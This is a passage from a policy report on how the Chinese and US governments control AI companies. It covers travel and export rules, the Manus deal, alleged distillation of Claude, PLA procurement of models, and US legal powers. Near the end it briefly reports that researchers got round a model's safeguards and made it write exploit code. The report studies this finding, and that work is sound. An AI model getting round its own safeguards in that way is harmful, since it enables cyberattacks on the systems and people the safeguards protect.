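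Later that month, officials extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report of 28 September. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises the report. The government planned to add more people over time. *怕都跑去美國* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same report, notes that this is not a complete ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone on the list.

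These travel controls can make it harder for companies to refuse the state, because the only way Chinese companies are known to have avoided a request for data is by leaving the country. A founder who cannot travel without permission has largely lost that option, and one whose family also needs permission has a further reason not to annoy officials. There is no public evidence that officials have withheld permission to punish a company for refusing a request. Officials have said the controls are meant to protect technology, and their choice of whom to restrict suggests that this is at least part of the aim.

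Travel approval could also directly affect a restraint agreement, because researchers from rival companies would probably need to meet, inspect each other's work and sometimes report a problem in person. If the Chinese government decides which researchers may travel, it controls who can speak for a Chinese company abroad.

### Export controls on AI models

In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry met technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The limits could have covered unreleased models, closed models and models that anyone can download. One source said that officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology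 a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Officials had not decided whether to introduce any limits, or what their scope would be. None of the three companies commented.

It is unclear whether the companies argued against the idea, but they had reason to. Chinese companies have gained many users abroad by offering cheap models that anyone can download. American companies faced similar pressure at the time, because the US government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June.

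The proposal that followed on 16 October was milder than some of the ideas in the July report. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The draft distinguishes between letting foreigners use a model and letting them have it:

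- A foreign customer could still use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, even if the model contained controlled technology.
- A company that wanted to install such a model on computers abroad would come under the controls.
- Technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers would be exempt.
- Exports of open-source technology would qualify for simpler licensing, as would Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad.

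The commerce ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October, before the rules were final. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another AI company, MiniMax, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). DeepSeek's models were already in use around the world, so the registration changed little for its existing users. It mainly gave officials advance notice of releases that the company had previously managed itself.

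The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse, and gave the example of AI systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. If the ministry is sincere, the controls could help China keep an international promise not to spread dangerous models, because a company would find it harder to evade such a promise if it had to register every transfer. But export controls apply to what leaves the country, so they would not stop a company from training a dangerous model at home or giving it to a Chinese ministry.

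### Ant and Didi

Chinese technology companies are not simply arms of the state, or regulators would not have needed to stop Ant Group from holding what would have been the largest share sale in history. Ant, a payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise more than $34 billion. On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech accusing China's regulators of stifling innovation and its banks of thinking like pawnshops. Four financial regulators summoned him and two Ant executives for an interview on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

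Ant complied, accepting the suspension and reorganising itself under closer financial supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his voting share fell from more than 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. Six months later, regulators fined the group about 7.1 billion yuan ($985 million). There was a reasonable case for stricter rules, because Ant arranged huge numbers of loans while banks carried most of the risk, but the timing suggests that Ma's speech mattered too. His case shows that a founder's interests can differ from the state's, and how much a founder can lose after criticising regulators in public, even if he later obeys them.

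Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, came closer to defying the state. It listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion, although the CAC had reportedly urged it to check its data security first. Two days later, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review. It then told app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and in July the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023.

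The CAC accused Didi of ignoring explicit instructions, pretending to comply and deliberately evading supervision. If true, this shows Didi resisting its home state, but the accusation comes from the regulator that was punishing the company, and Didi never contested it in open court. Didi's decision to go ahead with its listing against informal advice is better evidence that it acted on its own judgement. Its managers may have thought that the CAC would not undo a listing after foreign investors had paid for their shares, but the CAC acted against the company two days later.

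### Manus and the attempt to move abroad

Butterfly Effect, the start-up that makes the AI agent Manus, tried to move beyond the Chinese government's reach. It began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta acquired it that December for about $2 billion. The deal appeared to take place outside China, between an American buyer and a Singapore seller, as Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* observes.

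The Chinese government intervened in the deal anyway. While officials investigated, they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report that ThePrint cites. On 27 April 2026, an office under the NDRC prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reproduces the one-sentence announcement, which gave no reason beyond "laws and regulations". OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the announcement did not name Meta.

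The office acted through China's security review of foreign investment. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), an analysis by a Beijing lawyer, calls the order probably the first publicly reported block of a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under rules dating from 2021. The Chinese government apparently claimed authority over the deal because the company still had ties to China. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) reports that two affiliates in Beijing were still active and that the company had not legally separated its technology from its Chinese businesses. The parties had also reportedly failed to follow the procedures for sending technology and data abroad.

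Meta complied. On 11 August Manus announced that it would leave Meta and delete some data that users had generated since the acquisition, "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, bought the company back for $2 billion, and its three founders took charge again on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). By October Manus had secured another $500 million in funding.

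Manus never publicly refused an order. If the reports that it skipped export procedures are accurate, it evaded one for a few months. Otherwise, the case shows only that the founders and the government wanted different things.

The case also shows how hard it can be for an AI company to change its home state. Manus had moved its headquarters, but some of its leaders and part of its business were still within the Chinese government's reach. The order also affected Meta, a foreign company with its own reasons to avoid a fight, since advertisers based in China bring it billions of dollars a year. Other founders could conclude that they should leave China before building anything valuable there, and the 2026 travel controls make leaving harder for those who have already succeeded. According to The Straits Times, the government has also investigated possible breaches of export controls by other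 AI start-ups that moved abroad.

### The dispute over Claude

A dispute in September 2026 offers the best evidence so far of leading Chinese AI companies acting against their government's wishes. It began with accusations that the companies had copied American models by distillation, or training one model on the answers of a more capable one.

On 8 September, US law-enforcement and intelligence agencies said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had used distillation on a large scale. They said that the Chinese government may have known about it, and that the distillation could strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also reports China's reply. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the next day that China's progress in AI came from technological self-reliance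 and open cooperation, and asked the United States not to make false accusations or smear China. In that account, she did not specifically say whether the government had known about the distillation.

Anthropic published its own allegations on 10 September. It said that seven Chinese companies had been passing their customers' requests to its model Claude in order to collect the answers. Stan puts the total at about 190 million exchanges, very unevenly divided:

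| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | about 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | not given |

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days without telling its users. According to InternetUA's account of the allegation, the forwarded requests contained names, email addresses, corporate information and other confidential data from hundreds of people. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and benefits if customers distrust them. But it published figures for each campaign and described how it detected them, so the companies have specific claims to rebut.

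The allegation about user data seems to have worried the Chinese government more than the one about copying. On 22 September The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials had visited their offices and questioned executives and staff, according to Sputnik. The officials feared that the companies had exposed sensitive military, police and business data to an American company and broken China's data rules. The CAC summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named. Because of the examples in Anthropic's report, it soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot rather than Alibaba, whose campaign was much larger.

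This suggests that the US agencies and the CAC could both be right. Officials may have known that companies were copying American models and tolerated it, without knowing that the companies were also sending Chinese users' data to Claude. The agencies said only that the government may have known, not that it had ordered the copying, and they belong to a rival state, so their statement is weak evidence that the copying was government policy.

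If Anthropic's account is accurate, DeepSeek and Moonshot evaded rules that their home state wanted them to follow, apparently to improve their products. Neither is known to have refused the CAC anything once it started asking questions. The CAC regulates these companies closely and can question their staff at any time, yet it seems to have learned about the data from a foreign company's report, after millions of exchanges. A government that missed this might also miss a training run that its companies had reasons to hide, so a restraint agreement could not rely on Chinese officials alone to detect cheating.

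The investigation was still open on 22 September. The CAC had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. A month later, the investigation had still not shut DeepSeek out of foreign markets, and the company completed its registration to license models abroad.

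## How much do Chinese AI companies do for the military?

When Chinese regulators investigated DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026, they reportedly feared that the two companies had exposed military data. If they had, people who handle such data had been using the companies' models. That would not make either company a military supplier, since an officer can use a chatbot without its maker knowing. Public records show the PLA seeking DeepSeek's models and, less often, Alibaba's. They also show that hundreds of smaller companies sell it AI. There is much less evidence that the leading AI companies deal directly with the PLA.

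### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology, industry and research. Under an earlier policy, begun in 1978, Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, partly to help the economy. President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). His successor, Xi Jinping, made it a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission, chaired by Xi, to direct it.

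Several other bodies carry out the policy. The Central Military Commission oversees the PLA's purchasing. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises much of the technology industry, and an agency under it licenses arms production. Provinces and cities run their own military-civil fusion zones and invest in companies. The most important change for AI companies has been in procurement, where the government has tried since 2013 to let more civilian companies compete for defence contracts.

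Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) argued that military-civil fusion was an aspiration that outsiders were mistaking for a finished system. The policy faced serious obstacles, they wrote, including the entrenched position of state-owned arms makers. They were disputing American officials who sometimes describe it as if it gave the PLA automatic access to whatever a Chinese company invents. Xi would have had less reason to create a commission for joining the military and civilian sectors if they had already been working well together.

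Their account is now five years old, and private companies win more of the PLA's AI work than it might suggest. But McFaul and colleagues still find high barriers for newcomers, especially in major weapons. They also say it is unclear whether the policy caused the growth in private suppliers, since China's technology industry was growing quickly anyway.

The Chinese government now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less. Asia Times notes that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 does not mention it, although the plan still calls for integrated national strategies and capabilities. The government may have dropped the term because it had become an irritant in relations with the United States. Outsiders can infer little from the change about how much civilian technology the PLA is getting.

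### How a civilian model reaches the PLA

A civilian AI model can reach the PLA in at least four ways:

- A PLA unit publishes a request on a procurement website, companies bid, and the unit announces the winner. Sometimes it names a single supplier without a competition.
- An integrator, which assembles systems from other companies' products, builds the model into software or equipment and sells the result to the PLA.
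- A university adapts the model in military research. Beihang University, for example, has filed a patent application that uses DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms choose targets, according to Reuters.
- A PLA unit downloads a model whose weights are public and runs it on its own computers.

Downloading an open model requires no help from its developer, and the developer can do little to prevent it. In 2024, researchers linked to the PLA described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

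"China's military uses DeepSeek" could mean that the military downloaded the model, that an integrator sold it a system containing the model, or that DeepSeek signed a contract with it. Only a contract with DeepSeek would show that the company had agreed to work for the military, and even that would not show whether it had agreed freely.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two methods gave different results. Their definition of AI was broad, covering drones, robots, simulators and data systems as well as language models, but not medical products. In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract.

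The study divided the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Total value, where known | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
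| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. But the largest suppliers were mostly state-owned arms makers and universities with old military ties. The state-owned electronics company CETC won 90 contracts.

A nontraditional vendor can still have close ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, which sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, counts as nontraditional because it does not report state ownership. Yet two provincial-level governments had invested in it, and its founder had been a senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute. State funds also own parts of civilian AI companies such as Z.ai, so the label is weak evidence of whether a supplier could turn the PLA down.

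None of the private suppliers profiled in the study is one of the five leading Chinese AI companies. The most successful supplier, iFlytek Digital, had 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a decision-support system. Only five of the 331 organisations with a known headquarters were in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based.

The size of the contracts may help explain this, since a company raising billions of dollars, like DeepSeek, has little commercial reason to bid for work worth $170,000. Smaller companies have more to gain, because a public contract can lead to better-paid, invitation-only work, and registered military suppliers can receive subsidies. Across all the notices, 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders, so the PLA can apparently obtain a good deal of AI without forcing anyone to supply it.

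The study's figures don't include classified contracts or a set of notices from early 2023, and about a quarter of the notices in the study give no price. The contracts with known prices came to $535.5 million over two years, a small fraction of China's military spending.

### What the PLA asks for

Requests to suppliers show more about what the PLA wants than award notices do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. Some were for software to predict events from news and social media, or to make and detect deepfakes. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

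Most budgets were small, and the PLA often wanted results in three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think this suggests the PLA was experimenting, and they found no requests for major weapons systems. They also think the requests were unusually detailed because the PLA was trying to attract companies that had not worked with it before. The documents have since disappeared from the public internet, and the study does not cite individual ones because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check its interpretations.

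*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reports later requests by PLA units for systems using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, analyze flight paths and compare images. A PLA laboratory wanted 16 advanced Nvidia chips for research with versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

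A March 2025 request from a military unit in Anhui province comes closest to the hypothetical grid-attack model. The unit asked for a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks and defence) that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and be capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The unit did not need DeepSeek to train a new model for this, because a supplier could adapt a published one. McFaul and Bresnick use these examples to argue for tighter limits on chip exports, so they had a reason to choose striking ones. They also acknowledge that public documents cannot show how widely the PLA uses AI.

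Interest in DeepSeek grew quickly during 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau 2025), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the notices on the procurement website, which carries about 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the contracts for these tools.

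One of the largest winners was Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that builds its computers mainly around Huawei chips and has clearance for classified work. It is an example of the integrator route, since it can sell the PLA a machine that runs DeepSeek without DeepSeek taking part in the sale.

Some PLA researchers have reservations about DeepSeek's models. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at an army academy warned that R1 was too large for small drones, while the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others worried that publicly available code would make military systems easier to attack. If the PLA wanted DeepSeek to fix such problems, it would need the company's cooperation as well as its downloadable models.

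Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records in October 2025 and reached similar conclusions. A dozen PLA tenders it saw from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek, and only one referred to Qwen. Jamestown's count was higher, but Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind it. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres per hour.

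Some of the claims in these documents may be advertising. Researchers in Xi'an said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not confirm this or establish whether all the products in the records existed.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

The public evidence is strongest for the kinds of military use that require least from the companies.

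| What might be happening | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA uses the company's open model | Strong evidence from tenders, patents and research papers | Some evidence, as a few PLA requests name Qwen |
| An integrator sells the PLA a system containing the model | Good evidence, including the contracts that Cheung and Lau describe | Plausible, but these studies describe no completed sale |
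| The company itself works for the PLA | The US government alleges it, and these studies describe no contract | The US government alleges it, Alibaba denies it, and these studies describe no contract |

The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The published statement included no evidence, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions about military use. If DeepSeek did provide support willingly, it has a working relationship with the PLA that does not appear in the procurement records. The charge is much weaker if the department meant only that the PLA uses models DeepSeek publishes.

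The allegations against Alibaba are more specific. According to Asia Times, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the PLA access to customers' internet addresses, payment records and other data. Alibaba employees also allegedly told the PLA about unfixed software flaws, according to the memo. Either kind of help would require people inside Alibaba to take part, whereas the PLA can use an open model without the developer's involvement.

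Alibaba called the accusations a malicious attempt to undermine trade relations. The memo reportedly relied on top-secret intelligence, so outsiders cannot examine the evidence, and the allegation comes from the government of China's main rival. Still, Alibaba has customer data from its cloud computing business, which a company offering only downloadable models would not have. DeepSeek appears more often in the PLA's records, but the most detailed allegation of direct help concerns Alibaba.

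iFlytek Digital shows how difficult it can be to connect a contract with a better-known company. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. The people who ultimately benefited from the new ownership included iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues counted contracts towards a parent company only where the subsidiary named its parent on its website, so a leading AI company could work for the PLA through a separate business without appearing in their results.

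There is less public evidence about ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to Z.ai in January 2025, alleging that the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military.

### The 1260H list

The 1260H list is the Pentagon's published list of companies that it classes as Chinese military companies. It takes its name from a section of the US defence authorisation law for the 2021 fiscal year. A company can qualify only if it operates in the United States, directly or indirectly, and provides commercial services, manufactures, produces or exports, as Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) explains. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it must also meet at least one of two tests:

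- It acts on behalf of certain Chinese military, security or other government bodies, is affiliated with them, or is under their direct or indirect ownership or control.
- It is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry.

Neither test requires a contract with the PLA. The ownership test was originally narrower. According to an early analysis in Lawfare, it covered companies that the PLA or another body under the Central Military Commission owned or controlled, and companies acting on behalf of those bodies. The current version also counts affiliation and includes ties to civilian parts of the government.

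The test for contributors is also broad. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*, the Pentagon's grounds for listing companies include affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a location in a military-civil fusion zone and a licence for military production. The Pentagon cites several companies' "Little Giant" title, which the Chinese government gives to promising specialised firms, as evidence that they knowingly received state help connected with military planning.

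The Pentagon announced its latest list on 8 June 2026, adding Alibaba, the search company Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree, among others. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports that the full list has 188 entries. The Pentagon had announced an almost identical list on 13 February and then withdrawn it (DLA Piper, 2026). Asia Times attributes the withdrawal to concerns about diplomatic timing, which suggests that politics affected when the Pentagon named the companies, though not necessarily which ones.

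Alibaba is the only one of the five leading Chinese AI companies on the list. The notice describes Alibaba as "indirectly affiliated" with the agency that manages the central government's companies, and as a military-civil fusion contributor because of an affiliation with MIIT. It does not explain what either affiliation consists of or mention the PLA among its grounds for listing the company. Baidu's entry gives the same grounds. The entry for Tencent, one of DeepSeek's backers, alleges an indirect affiliation with the PLA.

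The list is therefore a poor measure of how much a company does for the military. It includes the drone maker JOUAV, which won 12 contracts in CSET's study, but not iFlytek Digital, which won 20. Some companies may be missing because the list covers only those that operate in the United States. In December 2025, a group of Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add companies from several more industries, including large AI models (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025).

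Alibaba said that it was not a military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). It sued the Pentagon in June, arguing that its listing had no basis in fact or law and that the process was unfair. Baidu and BYD also rejected their listings. In October, Alibaba won a court order against a related restriction on lobbying, but it was still on the list while its main challenge continued, according to Baptista and Chen's *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (2026).

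A listing bars the company from new Pentagon contracts and, from 2027, stops the Pentagon from buying its products through other suppliers, but it does not impose formal sanctions. It can also do other damage. Alibaba told the court that it was losing backers in the United States, and a source told Baptista and Chen that the company had dismissed dozens of its Washington lobbyists.

The broad criteria could weaken one incentive for Chinese companies to avoid working with the PLA. A large technology company can hardly avoid dealing with MIIT, which regulates its industry. If those dealings are enough to put it on the list, a company that turns down every military contract could still face the same penalty as one that accepts them.

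### What procurement records cannot show

Public procurement records cannot rule out classified work for the PLA, even by a company with no published contracts. Any classified contracts could also be the most important ones, since the public requests are mostly for small experiments.

The records also cannot show whether a company was coerced. An award notice looks the same whether the winner wanted the work or took it because an official had threatened its licence. Officials could apply that pressure privately, including through the company's Communist Party committee. The notices in CSET's study name at most three bidders each and do not list companies that decided not to bid. If the PLA privately asked DeepSeek for help and DeepSeek refused, the procurement website would not record it. If the request came from military intelligence, the National Intelligence Law could oblige DeepSeek to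 keep it secret.

Most companies can probably decline ordinary PLA work, because many others are willing to bid for it. A leading AI company might find it harder to refuse if the PLA wanted one of its unreleased models, since no integrator could supply that model instead. Integrators can already supply public models, so a promise by DeepSeek not to work for the PLA would do little to limit military use of its models unless it also restricted which models DeepSeek publishes.

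## What can the US government compel an AI company to do?

The US government can secretly order an AI company to hand over a foreign user's conversations. In June 2026, it used only a letter to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models worldwide. It is much less clear whether the government could make a company train a new model or remove the safeguards from an existing one.

Suppose American officials asked a company in San Francisco for the same things the Chinese officer requested in Hangzhou: a foreign engineer's conversations with a chatbot, a copy of an unreleased model's weights, and a new model for attacking power grids. The Chinese officer could cite one broad duty to support intelligence work for all three requests. The Americans would need a different statute for the conversations than for the weights or the new model, and each statute has its own rules on who must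 approve the demand and how the company can challenge it.

### Getting a user's conversations

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American providers. A special court that sits in secret approves the collection rules for up to a year at a time, but it does not approve each target. The Attorney General or the Director of National Intelligence then sends the provider a directive, which Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* describes as compulsory legal process. The Director's office estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

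Companies still have to obey Section 702, although it is no longer in force. It was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not extended it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). But the secret court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Supporters of the programme hoped to revive it through the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Their opponents want the agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. Such a rule would not protect users abroad, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article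 by the privacy group anoni.net, points out.

An AI company very probably counts as a provider. In 2024 Congress extended Section 702 to most businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change let the government compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies. Makers of encrypted messaging apps can sometimes reply that they cannot read what the government wants, but a chatbot company usually can't, because its model needs the unencrypted text of a question to answer it. Safety measures can also increase the amount of data available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company keeps customers' data from its Fable model for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse.

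China's internet regulator had some reason to worry when it learned of allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed Chinese users' requests to Claude. Once the data was on an American company's computers, US agencies might be able to demand it without telling anyone in China.

A company can ask the secret court to cancel a directive. Yahoo, which had given Chinese officials information about Shi Tao's emails, challenged one in 2007 under the law that preceded Section 702. It refused to comply, lost, and appealed. The government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began to comply before losing the appeal in 2008. Yahoo could take its objections to independent judges, which no company is known to have done in China. But the public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013, so a foreign partner would have learned of the dispute about five years after it ended.

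For less revealing records, the FBI can use a national security letter, which a senior FBI official can sign without going to a judge. The power to issue these letters has no expiry date. A letter can demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the content of conversations. The FBI can also forbid the company to mention the letter if it certifies that disclosure could cause certain kinds of harm, such as danger to national security. The company can challenge both the demand and the gag in court. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet business in New York, received a letter in 2004 and sued. He could not publicly identify himself as the recipient until 2010, and the last restrictions on what he could say ended in 2015.

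### Apple and the All Writs Act

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other work. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Act is still in force, and a judge has to approve any order under it.

In February 2016 the FBI used the All Writs Act to seek Apple's help unlocking an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a shooting that killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The attacker worked for San Bernardino County, which owned the phone and had issued it to him for work. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let investigators guess the passcode without the phone erasing its data. Apple refused in an open letter. Its lawyers argued that Congress had never given courts this power, that the work would take six to ten people two to four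 weeks, and that forcing engineers to write code violated the company's freedom of speech.

The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case in March, so no higher court decided who was right. A judge in Brooklyn had already refused to issue a similar order in a drug case, because he thought the government was asking for a power that Congress had considered and not granted.

In the Apple case, an American company publicly refused a government demand and stayed in business. The case is weaker evidence that a company would win in court, because the government withdrew its demand before a ruling. The All Writs Act only supports a case or warrant that is already before a court. A judge might use it to make an AI company recover a suspect's deleted conversations, but it would be little help to an official who wanted an AI model for attacking power grids.

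### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President require any company capable of the work to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and put it ahead of other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Presidents have delegated these powers to government departments, and the Pentagon uses them routinely to get parts for weapons on time.

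The government pays the company for its work. If the company wilfully refuses an order, it faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year. The fine would deter an AI company even less than the one in China's Data Security Law, so the prison term and the government's power to seek a court order matter more. The Act does not automatically forbid a company to talk about an order, but the government can classify the details of the work.

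Another part of the Act lets the government demand information. In 2023 President Biden used it to issue an order requiring companies to report on their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. A future government could use the same power to check whether companies were complying with an international agreement.

The Defense Production Act's main powers expire unless Congress extends them, whereas the All Writs Act is permanent. A company that received a Defense Production Act order in December 2026 would first need to check that the latest extension was still in force. The Act's limits became an urgent question for AI companies earlier in 2026, when officials threatened to use it against Anthropic.

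### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

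Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government's order took the models off the market worldwide within hours, without a hearing or a judge's approval.

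The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the government first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He also claimed that the technique could make a cyberweapon work.

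Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. The technique made Fable identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including weaker ones of its own and a Chinese one, and all eight could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for others to test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

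Commerce's legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, and the government does not publish it. Commerce had often sent them to companies that sold chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

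According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations allow the Commerce Department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

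The second power is a weak basis for an order that applied equally to a Canadian accountant. Both powers also apply only if access to a model counts as an export. A user of Fable receives answers to questions, but never the model itself. Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if those controls already covered it.

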